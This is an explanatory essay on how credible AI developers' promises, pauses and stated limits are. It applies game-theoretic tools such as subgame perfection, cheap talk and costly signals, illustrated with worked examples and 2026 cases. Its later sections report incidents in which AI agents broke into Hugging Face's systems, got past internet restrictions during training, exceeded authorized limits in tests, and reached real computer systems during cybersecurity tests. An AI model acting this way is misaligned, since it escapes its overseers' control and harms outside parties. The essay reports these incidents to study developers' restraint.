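# Whether promises of support and stated limits can be relied on in AI development

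## What it means to rely on a promise or a stated limit

Companies that develop AI promise to support partners, share results, pay for safety research and pause their work if it becomes too dangerous. They also state limits that they say they will never cross. Rivals, partners and regulators must decide how far to rely on these statements when they plan. Economists and political scientists have studied the same decision since the 1950s, mostly in wage bargaining and nuclear deterrence, and their basic tools apply fairly well to AI.

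Suppose a small software company wants to build its product on a large developer's AI model. The developer has promised to keep the model running at today's price for three years. If the company relies on that promise, it can write everything for that one model and avoid paying for a second supplier. If the developer then withdraws the model after a year, the product stops working and the customers leave.

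Suppose a developer's closest rival announces that it will stop training any model capable of serious cyberattacks. If the rival really will stop, the developer has time for a few more months of testing before its own release. Otherwise, the developer may lose its market because of the delay.

Planners in such cases can err by relying on an empty commitment or by dismissing a real one. A rival that believes an empty pledge slows down alone and falls behind. If it dismisses a real pledge, it cuts its own testing short to beat a competitor that has already stopped. The software company loses its product if it relies on an empty promise, and pays for a second supplier it never needs if it doubts a real one. A regulator that trusts an empty limit leaves out a rule the public needed. This is usually the worse mistake for a regulator, because other people bear most of the harm. But if it distrusts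 a real limit, its inspectors spend their time on a company that would have behaved anyway, and developers learn that they gain nothing from restraint.

The most important developers here are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual tasks. Their promises to hold back attract so much attention because of this aim. Many of those promises appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which safeguards it requires at which level of model capability. For instance, a framework might require stronger protection against theft once a model can help someone build a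 weapon. The developer writes the framework and can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause.

### Promises, threats and limits

*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes, defines a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if the other side acts as one wishes, and a threat as a pledge to inflict harm if it does not. A threat burdens its maker only when it fails and the maker has to carry it out, whereas a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because the other side has done its part and now expects delivery. This explains much of the trouble with promises of support, since the maker has to deliver after it already has what it wanted.

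In looser everyday usage, a developer that says it will pause is also making a promise, even if it asks for nothing in return. An unconditional promise holds whatever anyone else does, so unconditional backing continues however the supported party behaves. A conditional pledge binds only if a named condition holds. If a developer pledges to pause only if its rivals do, and they don't, it can carry on without breaking its pledge.

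A stated limit, or red line, is a line that a developer or government says it will not cross or let others cross. A limit on one's own conduct is a promise, while a limit on other people's conduct needs a threat behind it. Schelling (1960) explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* why such threats are fragile. Once the other side has crossed the line, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out would hurt both parties. Both would therefore prefer to conclude that nothing serious happened, and a vague line lets them do so. The same presumably applies to a developer judging whether its own model has crossed a line, except that the developer needs nobody else's agreement.

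Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making or breaking. Some cheap talk is true, but a dishonest company can make it as easily as an honest one. A costly signal is a statement or act with a downside that makes it less attractive to someone who does not mean it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), commitments that a party can reverse with little loss will not win large concessions in bargaining.

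A credible commitment is a pledge that others believe will hold, because keeping it will still suit the maker when the time comes. The belief and the incentive can each exist without the other. Patell and Guest define credibility by the belief alone, and note that an audience may hold that belief on reflection even where the incentive is missing. An audience can also fail to believe in a constraint that is real. Slantchev gives the example of an American president who cannot sign a treaty without Congress, facing a dictator who cannot imagine such a constraint. The talks may then run into the obstacle that the constraint should have helped them past. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about future AI systems rather than companies, covers both failures by defining an agent as good at commitment to the extent that others' picture of its future behaviour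 matches its own. She also warns that the ability to commit makes threats more effective as well as making peaceful agreements more stable, which applies equally to companies.

### Selten's test

The incentive half of the definition comes from the economist Reinhard Selten. Game theorists before him relied on the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The Academy explains that a Nash equilibrium requires sensible choices only along the path that play takes, so a threat that nobody tests can support an equilibrium even though its maker would never carry it out. Selten therefore required best choices at every stage from which the remaining moves form a game of their own (a "subgame"), including stages that play never reaches. He first called such an equilibrium perfect, then renamed it "subgame perfect" in *Reexamination of the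 Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* to distinguish it from a stricter notion. Karl-Göran Mäler, in his *Award ceremony speech* for Selten's Nobel prize, said that threats and promises are often empty because carrying them out would not be in the player's interest when the situation arises.

A pledge can be relied on if keeping it will still be the maker's best choice when the moment comes. This can be checked by working backwards from the last move. In the software company example, suppose the large developer gets 2 if the small company builds on its model and the developer keeps its promise. It gets 3 if it withdraws the model after the small company has built on it, perhaps because it wants the computing capacity for its own product. It gets 0 if the small company goes elsewhere. At the last move, the developer withdraws the model because it gets 3 rather than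 2. The difference of 1 is the temptation, written T, which is what the maker of a commitment would gain by breaking it. A small company that foresees this goes elsewhere at the start, so the developer gets 0.

The developer has lost 2 here because it could not bind itself to its promise. If a contract imposes a penalty of 2 for withdrawing, withdrawal yields only 1, so the developer keeps its word and both sides are better off. Schelling makes this point with the legal privileges of corporations, which include the "right" to be sued. A company that cannot be sued will have trouble borrowing money or doing business with anyone it might harm.

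To judge whether a company will keep a promise, one has to consider the payoffs it will face when the time comes to keep it. In AI, these may be very different from the payoffs when it made the promise. Patell and Guest discuss this problem for a government that promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A financial penalty that seems serious today might seem trivial after an AI-driven economic boom, and the officials who made the promise may have been replaced or have different aims. Similarly, a developer running third has little temptation to break a promise to pause, but keeping that promise could mean giving up a great deal once it leads.

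The other complication is that players may have unselfish motives. Selten's test allows for these, though it is sometimes misread as counting only selfish calculation. The Academy notes that payoffs in these games should capture everything the players care about; if the numbers stand for money alone, a perfectly rational player may cooperate out of concern for the other. A chief executive who would be ashamed to break a promise has a lower T than the company's accounts alone would indicate. Outsiders can see the accounts but mostly have to guess how ashamed the executive would be.

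### Two developers promise to pause

Suppose two developers each promise to pause training. Each then decides whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's decision. In game one, a developer that races alone takes the market. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the developer choosing the row.

| Game one | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Race** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

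If the rival pauses, racing yields 5 instead of 3, so T is 2. If the rival races, racing yields 1 instead of 0. Each developer does better by racing whatever the rival does, so both promises fail Selten's test, and the developers end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. This is the prisoners' dilemma. Making the pledge conditional on the rival's pause does not help by itself, because a developer still gains by racing when the rival pauses. Schelling analyzed a game with the same structure and concluded that if the two must move at the same time, both need a way to make enforceable promises.

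In game two, racing alone is less attractive, say because the lone racer expects to release something dangerous and to share in the damage.

| Game two | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival pauses, pausing now yields 4 and racing yields 3, so T is −1 and a developer that breaks its promise loses 1 even without a penalty. If the rival races, racing is still better. The promise therefore holds if each developer expects the other to keep it, and fails if either does not. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing yields 4q on average and racing yields 3q + (1 − q), so pausing is better when q exceeds one half.

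The Academy describes a similar game between two generals choosing war or peace. The only difference is that each general gets 2 from mutual war, which raises the required confidence from one half to two thirds because the generals have less to fear from the bad outcome. Schelling thought peace the most plausible result among rational players who make no mistakes and know each other's payoffs, though the Academy says not all game theorists agree. He also thought a little nervousness could prevent it. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

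In game two, simply announcing a plan to pause reassures a rival less than one might hope, because a developer that secretly intends to race would make the same announcement. That developer also wants its rival to pause, since it gets 3 if it races alone and 1 if both race.

Game one may be too pessimistic because it treats the race as a single event. Suppose the developers face the same choice repeatedly, and each will race forever after the other's first breach. Racing once then gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3), so both keep pausing as long as each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. The theory of repeated games generalises this result, and the Academy lists conditions that undermine it: many players, infrequent meetings, late discovery of what others did, and a high chance that the relationship ends. Several of these apply to AI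 development. Training runs happen out of sight, and a company that believes one lead will settle the contest expects no later rounds in which anyone could punish it.

Which game the developers are in depends on what a developer expects to gain by racing alone, and two companies may well disagree about that. If one believes its own payoffs are those of game one, it races, and the other has to race too, even if it sincerely preferred to pause.

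### How likely is likely enough?

A planner rarely knows whether a commitment will hold and has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the maker keeps it. The planner can rely on the commitment or hedge, for instance by paying for a second supplier. Compared with hedging, relying gains G if the maker keeps the commitment and loses L if the maker breaks it. On average, then, relying is better by

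pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when

p > L / (G + L).

This value is the reliance threshold, the lowest probability of a commitment being kept at which relying on it is worthwhile. If the software company gains 2 from a kept promise and loses 6 from a broken one, the threshold is 6/8, or 0.75. The same figures show the size of the two errors described earlier. Relying on the promise at a probability of 0.6 loses 1.2 on average, even though the promise is more likely than not to hold, and hedging at 0.9 gives up an average gain of 1.2.

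The threshold depends on what the planner stands to gain or lose, not on the developer's sincerity. For example, a company that could gain 6 or lose 2 should rely on a promise if the probability that it will be kept is above 0.25, while a regulator that could gain 2 or lose 18 should want a probability of 0.9. The two can agree about the developer, and one can still be right to rely on the promise while the other is right not to. The threshold of one half in game two comes from the same formula, with G and L both equal to 1.

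This is mildly good news for the maker, which seldom has to convince anyone completely. Part of Patell and Guest's case is that a rival state already unsure whether powerful AI would threaten its survival may need only somewhat more confidence to stay below the point at which it would start a preventive war. A conditional pledge is harder to rely on, because the condition must hold and the maker must then keep its word. If the condition has a 0.8 chance of holding, and the maker would then keep its word with probability 0.9, the planner can rely on the promised conduct with a probability of only 0.72, which is too low for the software company.

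A planner can also reduce the potential loss. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but who each fear the other will cheat. If they split their gifts into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment. The software company could similarly move one feature at a time onto the developer's model, although it would also gain less in the early stages.

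The value of p depends largely on Selten's test, which is whether keeping the promise will suit the developer when the time comes. Suppose the software company is 80 per cent sure that it will. The company expects the developer to keep the promise with probability 0.95 in that case and 0.1 otherwise. Then p is 0.78, just above the threshold of 0.75. If the company is only 75 per cent sure, p falls to about 0.74, and it should pay for the second supplier.

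## What a commitment must cost to be believed

In the last example, a software company that was 75 per cent sure that keeping the promise would suit the developer estimated a probability of about 0.74 that the promise would be kept, just below the 0.75 it needed to do without a second supplier. The developer might try to raise that estimate by repeating its promise more firmly, but a developer that planned to withdraw the model would do the same. A statement is evidence of sincerity only if insincere developers are less willing to make it.

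### How much talk can convey

Talk can be informative even between parties whose interests differ. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender with private information and a receiver who hears the sender's message, then chooses an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender will not reveal exactly what it knows. At best, it indicates which of several ranges contains the truth, and its messages become more informative as their interests get closer.

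Suppose a developer has privately decided how long to pause, and its rival thinks every length from 0 to 12 months is equally likely. The rival wants to plan on the true length, but the developer wants it to plan on one month more, because a rival that expects a longer pause will move more slowly. If the rival believed exact figures, a developer planning a six-month pause would say seven, so the rival cannot believe them.

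*Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture (Wolitzky 2024), gives a formula for the most that talk can convey when each side's loss grows with the square of the error. In this example, the developer can credibly say only whether its pause will be shorter or longer than four months. The rival plans on two months if it hears "shorter" and eight if it hears "longer". A developer planning exactly four months would like the rival to plan on five, which is equally far from two and eight, so no developer on either side of that line gains by lying. Talk could separate three ranges if the developer wanted the rival to overestimate by only half a month, but would convey nothing if it wanted an overestimate of three months or more.

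Many AI pledges can convey even less through words alone, because the audience has a yes-or-no decision to make. Wolitzky notes that talk conveys nothing when the sender always wants the receiver to say yes. A developer usually wants its rival to slow down and its customers to sign up, whether or not it means to keep its word.

An exception arises when the sender has two things to talk about. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale, so the buyer ignores general praise, but the seller can credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A developer might similarly be able to tell a partner credibly which of two promises is firmer. But the example depends on the seller not caring which good the buyer picks, and Wolitzky is unsure whether the result would hold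 if the seller had even a slight preference.

Bayes' rule shows how far a pledge should move a planner. Suppose the planner thinks a developer has a 0.4 chance of being sincere. Suppose also that 90 per cent of sincere developers would make a certain pledge, and so would 60 per cent of insincere ones. After hearing the pledge, the planner should put the probability of sincerity at

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

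If only 10 per cent of insincere developers would make the pledge, the probability that a developer who makes it is sincere rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Sincere developers pledge at the same rate in both cases, so the rise comes entirely from fewer insincere developers pledging. If sincere developers always keep their word and insincere ones never do, a planner with the software company's threshold of 0.75 can rely on the pledge only if at most 20 per cent of insincere developers would make it.

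A developer's silence is also evidence. In the 60 per cent case, a developer that declines to make the pledge has only about a 0.14 chance of being sincere. Developers may therefore make a common pledge to avoid looking worse than everyone else, and the pledge becomes weaker evidence of sincerity as more of them make it insincerely.

### Penalties for a breach and prices paid in advance

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a political leader can make a statement costly. He can tie his hands, so that he will suffer later if he doesn't follow through, typically because the public at home would punish him. Fearon calls this suffering "audience costs". Or he can sink costs by spending money in advance, for instance by mobilizing troops. The political scientist Dan Reiter traces the idea of tying hands to Schelling, who proposed that states should make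 breaking their word impossible or far too damaging to themselves. Binding alliance treaties were one way of doing this during the Cold War.

Let K be the penalty for breaking a promise. If K is at least as large as the temptation T, a developer gains nothing by breaking its promise, assuming that others would notice. The contract penalty in the software example worked this way, and in game one, where T was 2, a penalty of 3 would keep a developer from racing. A developer that keeps its promise never incurs the penalty, so one that already intends to keep it gives up little by tying its hands.

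If the penalty K is large enough, even an insincere developer that makes the pledge will keep it. Unlike in the Bayes example, the penalty doesn't have to deter insincere developers from pledging. Patell and Guest prove a version of this for a state that promises not to exploit overwhelming power. In their basic model, both restrained and aggressive states make the promise, and both keep it if the penalty is at least as large as what the aggressive state would gain by breaking it. The other side learns nothing about the state's character but can predict what it will do, which should be enough for a planner who cares only about conduct.

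A developer that pays in advance loses the money whether or not it later keeps its promise, so the payment leaves T unchanged. The payment can only serve as evidence of sincerity, and only if sincere developers will make it and insincere ones will not. This requires that sincere developers gain more from being believed than insincere ones do.

Sincere developers may well gain less from being believed than insincere ones. Suppose a sincere developer has the payoffs of game two. If its rival believes it, both pause and it gets 4. Otherwise both race and it gets 1, so being believed is worth 3 to it. An insincere developer has the payoffs of game one. It gets 5 if its rival believes it and 1 if not, so being believed is worth 4 to it. If making a commitment lowers a developer's payoff by 2, both developers still gain by making it. If it lowers the payoff by 3.5, only the insincere developer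 still gains. With these payoffs, no reduction would deter only the insincere developer. If that developer could get only 3.5 by racing alone, being believed would be worth 2.5 to it, and a reduction between 2.5 and 3 would deter it but not the sincere one. But that range is narrow and hard to hit when outsiders do not know the payoffs.

Patell and Guest find the same obstacle among states. A restrained state that reassures its rivals avoids a preventive war, which they would start to stop it from becoming too strong. An aggressive state that reassures them also avoids the war, and can then dominate them, so it will give up at least as much to reassure them as the restrained state would. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk costs cannot reveal restraint in this setting, although voters might be angrier with a leader who breaks a promise after spending a lot of money on it.

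Fearon's own model is about threats. In equilibrium, leaders who tie their hands or sink costs never bluff; they always respond if challenged. Fearon admits that some leaders do bluff in practice and that his model does not explain why. In the model, leaders also do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands creates a greater risk of war because it makes backing down harder. Similarly, a heavy penalty for breaking an unconditional promise to pause could keep an AI developer paused while its rival raced ahead.

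### Costs that continue and costs that come back

Fearon's two methods differ in when the cost falls and whether it depends on a breach. Tied hands cost something later, and only if the maker breaks the commitment, while sunk costs fall immediately whether or not the maker keeps it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) treats these two differences separately and so identifies two more methods. Installment costs fall in the future whatever the maker does. Reducible costs fall immediately, but the maker can offset them later by keeping the commitment.

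CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for a research centre at Georgetown University, gives AI examples of all four.

| Method | When the maker pays | Effect of keeping the commitment | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | The maker pays nothing | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Immediately | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
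| Installment costs | Later | None | Continuing verification of AI systems; tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Immediately | The maker offsets some or all of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

A public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands only if someone will punish it for skipping the tests. Otherwise it is cheap talk. The money spent on a testing facility is a sunk cost, but the facility also makes later tests cheaper, which reduces the temptation to skip them. Quek expects mixed cases like this and says that pure ones are rare.

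Quek's example of installment costs is an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing it afterwards adds installments for years. He estimates that a single base costs about $260 million a year to run, compared with a total of $384 million to build special weapons storage at existing European airbases. An ally that counted only construction would miss most of the expense. But whoever makes the commitment may be able to stop paying. Quek separates installments the maker cannot escape, perhaps because dismantling the base would cost more than running it, from those that are themselves promises and may need tied hands to support them. A developer's chip accounting looks like the second, weaker kind, since the developer can usually switch the system off.

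Reducible costs make a commitment more believable by making it easier to carry out. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but will suffer less if it has to fight, so its threat to fight is more believable. Quek says this may explain why inexpensive military gestures sometimes impress an opponent. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo, which did not help him win a war but meant fewer American civilians would be at risk in one. Similarly, a developer can make its promise to test its next model more believable by paying early for the staff and computing capacity the tests require.

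CSET's example of interpretable models fits this pattern if the investment makes it cheaper to keep some promise about safety. But the investment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company may want interpretable models for purely commercial reasons. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting models to follow instructions. Developers and governments would pay for much of this research anyway, so it shows little restraint unless they spend more than they otherwise would.

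Quek tested how people respond to each method in four experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low cost made the threat no more credible than a zero cost, but a high cost made it much more credible. Only reducible costs made the threat more credible at both levels.

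The jump at high costs makes sense for tied hands, since a penalty below T should not change anyone's behaviour. If the results carry over to AI, a token fine would not make a pledge more believable, but even a modest deposit, returned if the developer keeps its word, may help. This is uncertain because the participants judged threats between imaginary countries as outsiders with nothing at stake, and saw the costs only as bare numbers. In an earlier experiment that Quek ran as a game, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was informative, but their opponents gave way equally often with and without it.

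A high cost can also exclude sincere developers. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices if their competitors do not adopt them. Suppose 30 per cent of sincere developers can afford an expensive commitment and make it, while 5 per cent of insincere ones make it as a bluff. If the initial chance that a developer is sincere is 0.4, as before, it rises to 0.8 for a developer that makes the commitment and falls to about 0.33 for one that does not. Making the commitment should therefore raise a planner's confidence in a developer much more than not making it lowers that confidence.

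A cost that seems obvious to whoever makes a commitment may mean little to the audience. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that several signals sent at once can contradict each other. A signal can also cost more than its sender intended. For example, when the US government promotes "democratic AI", it shows commitment to certain values but risks alienating partners who do not share them and being accused of hypocrisy.

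### When the temptation grows

The analysis so far assumes that T and K stay fixed between making a promise and keeping it. Patell and Guest argue that powerful AI makes this assumption unsafe. They consider a case where the United States might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way indefinitely through every means of power. They are unsure such an advantage is possible, but rivals who fear it may attack early. The United States would therefore benefit from convincing rivals that it would not threaten their survival.

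The first difficulty is the "power shift". Suppose breaking a promise brings a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30. The net loss is 20, so the promise holds. If AI then raises the gain to 100, breaking the promise brings a net gain of 70, even though the promise and the penalty haven't changed. Someone who checked the commitment on the day it was signed would have found it very secure. If the gain doubled every year from 10, it would exceed the penalty before the end of the second year.

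The penalty for breaking a promise may shrink as well. States usually punish one another for broken promises in later dealings, but an overwhelmingly powerful state needs others' goodwill less. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited, though they cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found audience costs can make reassurances credible. They think a state would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant when it could have prospered peacefully, but they judge this loss too small to secure the promise without other measures. A company's shareholders might be just as forgiving if breaking a pledge to a competitor gave the company control of a huge market.

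A penalty large enough to matter in the future may be politically impossible today. Patell and Guest suggest raising the amount at stake as the economy grows, and staking things that powerful AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But the threat of losing artefacts might not deter a government that is ready to dominate the world.

The second difficulty is the "type shift", in which the people in charge change or their aims do. If the chance of a shift is 10 per cent each year and every shift ends the commitment, about 59 per cent of pledges would survive five years (0.9⁵). But not every shift ends a pledge. If only half did, the yearly risk would be 5 per cent and about 77 per cent of pledges would survive. These estimates may be too optimistic, because a promise not to abuse power may become harder to keep as the power comes within reach. An official's past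 restraint under ordinary limits may not predict what the same official would do without them.

Patell and Guest work out how much of this risk a rival can accept. The rival loses c from a preventive war and V, which is larger, from being overpowered later. If the restrained state turns aggressive with probability p, the rival's expected loss from waiting is pV, so it waits only if p is at most c/V. This is equivalent to the reliance threshold in the previous section. If being overpowered is five times as bad as war, the rival can accept a probability of up to 0.2, so it needs to be at least 80 per cent sure of continued restraint. A five-year pledge with a 59 per cent chance of survival provides much less assurance than that.

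New reassurances can help with changes of this kind. Regular diplomacy gives rivals fresh evidence about current leaders' aims, and appointing officials with records of restraint may add to it. Neither does much to address the power shift, because rivals can learn little from a sincere assurance today about how tempting a breach will be later.

### Removing the option

Both difficulties disappear if the maker of a promise cannot break it, because the promise would then hold however strong the temptation became and whatever new leaders wanted. Patell and Guest call measures that achieve this "foreclosure guarantees". A government could guarantee that its AI systems lack abilities that would give it a decisive advantage, such as designing devastating weapons or carrying out crippling cyberattacks. Or it could guarantee that the systems would refuse such work even if their operator asked for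 it.

Nobody can give such a guarantee yet. Developers cannot reliably make models refuse forbidden requests, and anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo much of its safety training. Rivals would also have to confirm that every known system was safe and that no secret one existed. A system that refused to design weapons might still make general scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons, or help build a successor that would not refuse.

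One could try to make each system insist that its successors carry the same guarantee. Patell and Guest point out that this would mean suppressing people's ability to change the system's goals, which many researchers consider necessary for correcting mistakes. The same technique could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones. This serious drawback applies to companies too, since a developer that could not alter its model's limits would also be unable to repair them.

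Patell and Guest's near-term proposals mostly adapt things that already exist. The United States has pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué, and developers already write model specifications, documents that describe how their models should behave. The government could add respect for sovereignty to these specifications and limit access to models whose specifications lack it. Congress could demand more information about secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike, but bills to reform its war powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023 all failed to become law. Limits built into AI chips may need several more years of development.

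Some of these measures could backfire. Tighter rules for secret AI weapons might reassure a rival about how the United States would use them, but might also make the rival think the weapons are coming. Patell and Guest do not think any single near-term measure would be enough, but hope that several together might be.

Patell and Guest label three other proposals as speculative. The first is escrow, in which the United States hands valuable resources to an independent third party and forfeits them if it breaks its promise. This is a reducible cost, and in principle it could be large enough to outweigh the temptation to break the promise. But if the third party returns everything after ten years, the United States can wait until then and break its promise without forfeiting anything. Patell and Guest therefore suggest keeping AI chips in another jurisdiction, where the United States could use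 them remotely and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. A powerful enough state might still take the chips back by force.

"Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would work only if they made up enough of the American arsenal to matter and neither side could make them register a false attack or miss a real one. A simpler constraint, such as a missile that disables itself in a rival's airspace, would be easier to build and to agree on. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop individuals from launching them without authorization, but these don't prevent the state from launching them.

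Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets if sensors detected a first strike. The nearest precedent is the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty does not depend on anyone's willingness to impose it. But a false alarm could be disastrous, and the risk grows with the size of the penalty.

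If rivals are certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them, Patell and Guest think credible restraint would take great political effort and technical breakthroughs. They think rivals will more likely be unsure, and so need less reassurance. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.7 chance that such an advantage is possible, a 0.7 chance that the United States would then get it, and a 0.5 chance that it would then abuse it. The overall risk is 0.245, slightly more than the 0.2 that the rival in the earlier example could accept. Lowering the chance of abuse from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the overall risk to 0.196, which is low enough to prevent a war. If the rival were certain of the first two points, the chance of abuse would have to fall to 0.2.

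A rival that expects to catch up in two years may need America's promise of restraint to last only that long. If the promise has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, it has an 81 per cent chance of lasting two years, just above the 80 per cent that the rival needs.

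## Delays and withheld releases as evidence of restraint

A developer can also offer its conduct as evidence of restraint, by holding back a finished model or delaying training it could have started. It can't recover the time it loses by doing so. How much a rival or regulator should infer from this depends on what the developer gave up, whether outsiders could see it, and whether an insincere company would have done the same.

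### The first Claude

Anthropic had trained a first version of its chat model, Claude, by the spring of 2022, but did not release Claude until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. CSET discussed the episode in a 2023 brief, as part of a case study of how companies send signals when they develop and release language models. It interpreted the delay as a costly signal of restraint, because Anthropic had given up possible revenue, and contrasted it with the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch seemed to have encouraged elsewhere.

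In hindsight, Anthropic probably lost a lot by waiting, because ChatGPT became the best-known product in the industry during those months. But nobody knew in the spring of 2022 how popular a chat model would be, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up much less. Outsiders also had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own account of the wait, and a company whose product wasn't ready could have given the same account. The episode is some evidence that Anthropic would avoid going first, but little evidence about whether it would stay out of a market that others had entered, since it released Claude once a rival had a comparable product on sale.

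The brief caused a dispute at OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote it, sat on the company's board. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained to her that the brief criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic while US regulators were investigating OpenAI. Toner defended it as academic work. The board dismissed Altman that month, after this and other disagreements. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Praise for one developer's restraint easily sounds like criticism of its rivals, so they have a motive to dispute it whether or not it is deserved.

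### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that such models could disrupt the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. On 9 June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's year, calls this sequence "Warn, Pause, Ship".

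According to Tech Trenches, a blog that is also critical of Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. Outsiders knew from April that the model existed and the public could not use it, but for February and March they have only Amodei's word.

An insincere company might have found some advantages in the same policy, since it could still have charged selected organizations for access, and calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its power. These advantages seem small compared with four months of lost general sales in a close race, so the decision is fairly good evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic can contain a danger it has recognized, because an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement.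 That access reduced the public's protection, even though Anthropic gave up the same sales.

### Stopping after something goes wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* notes that OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

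A second pause followed in September, when the Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It planned to resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards.

OpenAI lost working time to these pauses, and the attack on Hugging Face had an outside victim, so the public could at least see why OpenAI had stopped. But an insincere company would probably have stopped too. Suppose a planner gives a developer a 0.4 chance of being sincere, as in the earlier examples. After an attack like this one, perhaps 95 per cent of sincere developers would pause, and 80 per cent of insincere ones might too, because their customers and lawyers would insist on it. A pause then raises the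 probability of sincerity only to about 0.44, whereas carrying on would lower it to about 0.14. A planner therefore learns much more from a developer that fails to pause after an incident than from one that pauses.

Far fewer developers would delay work when nothing had gone wrong than after an incident. If 30 per cent of sincere developers and 10 per cent of insincere ones would delay without an incident, such a delay raises the probability that a developer is sincere from 0.4 to about 0.67. These percentages are invented, but a delay without an incident should still be stronger evidence of sincerity than one after an incident, as long as incidents push insincere developers to stop.

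OpenAI's decision about its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, falls between the two cases. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do in internal tests. OpenAI acted on its own tests and gave up the sales of a product it had planned to launch within weeks, which is more than it gave up by pausing after the July attack. But a company that cared only about profit could well have made the same choice, since customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and its maker might have to pay for the damage.

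Anthropic has also paused work after incidents. According to NDTV, it disclosed in October that four of its models had reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then suspended some of its cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning.

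### The delay of at least six weeks

Anthropic described its next delay as a precaution. On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a sequel to his September essay on slowing the industry down. He proposed new laws and listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own, including delaying the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.

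*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) than it had at the time. Anthropic therefore delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

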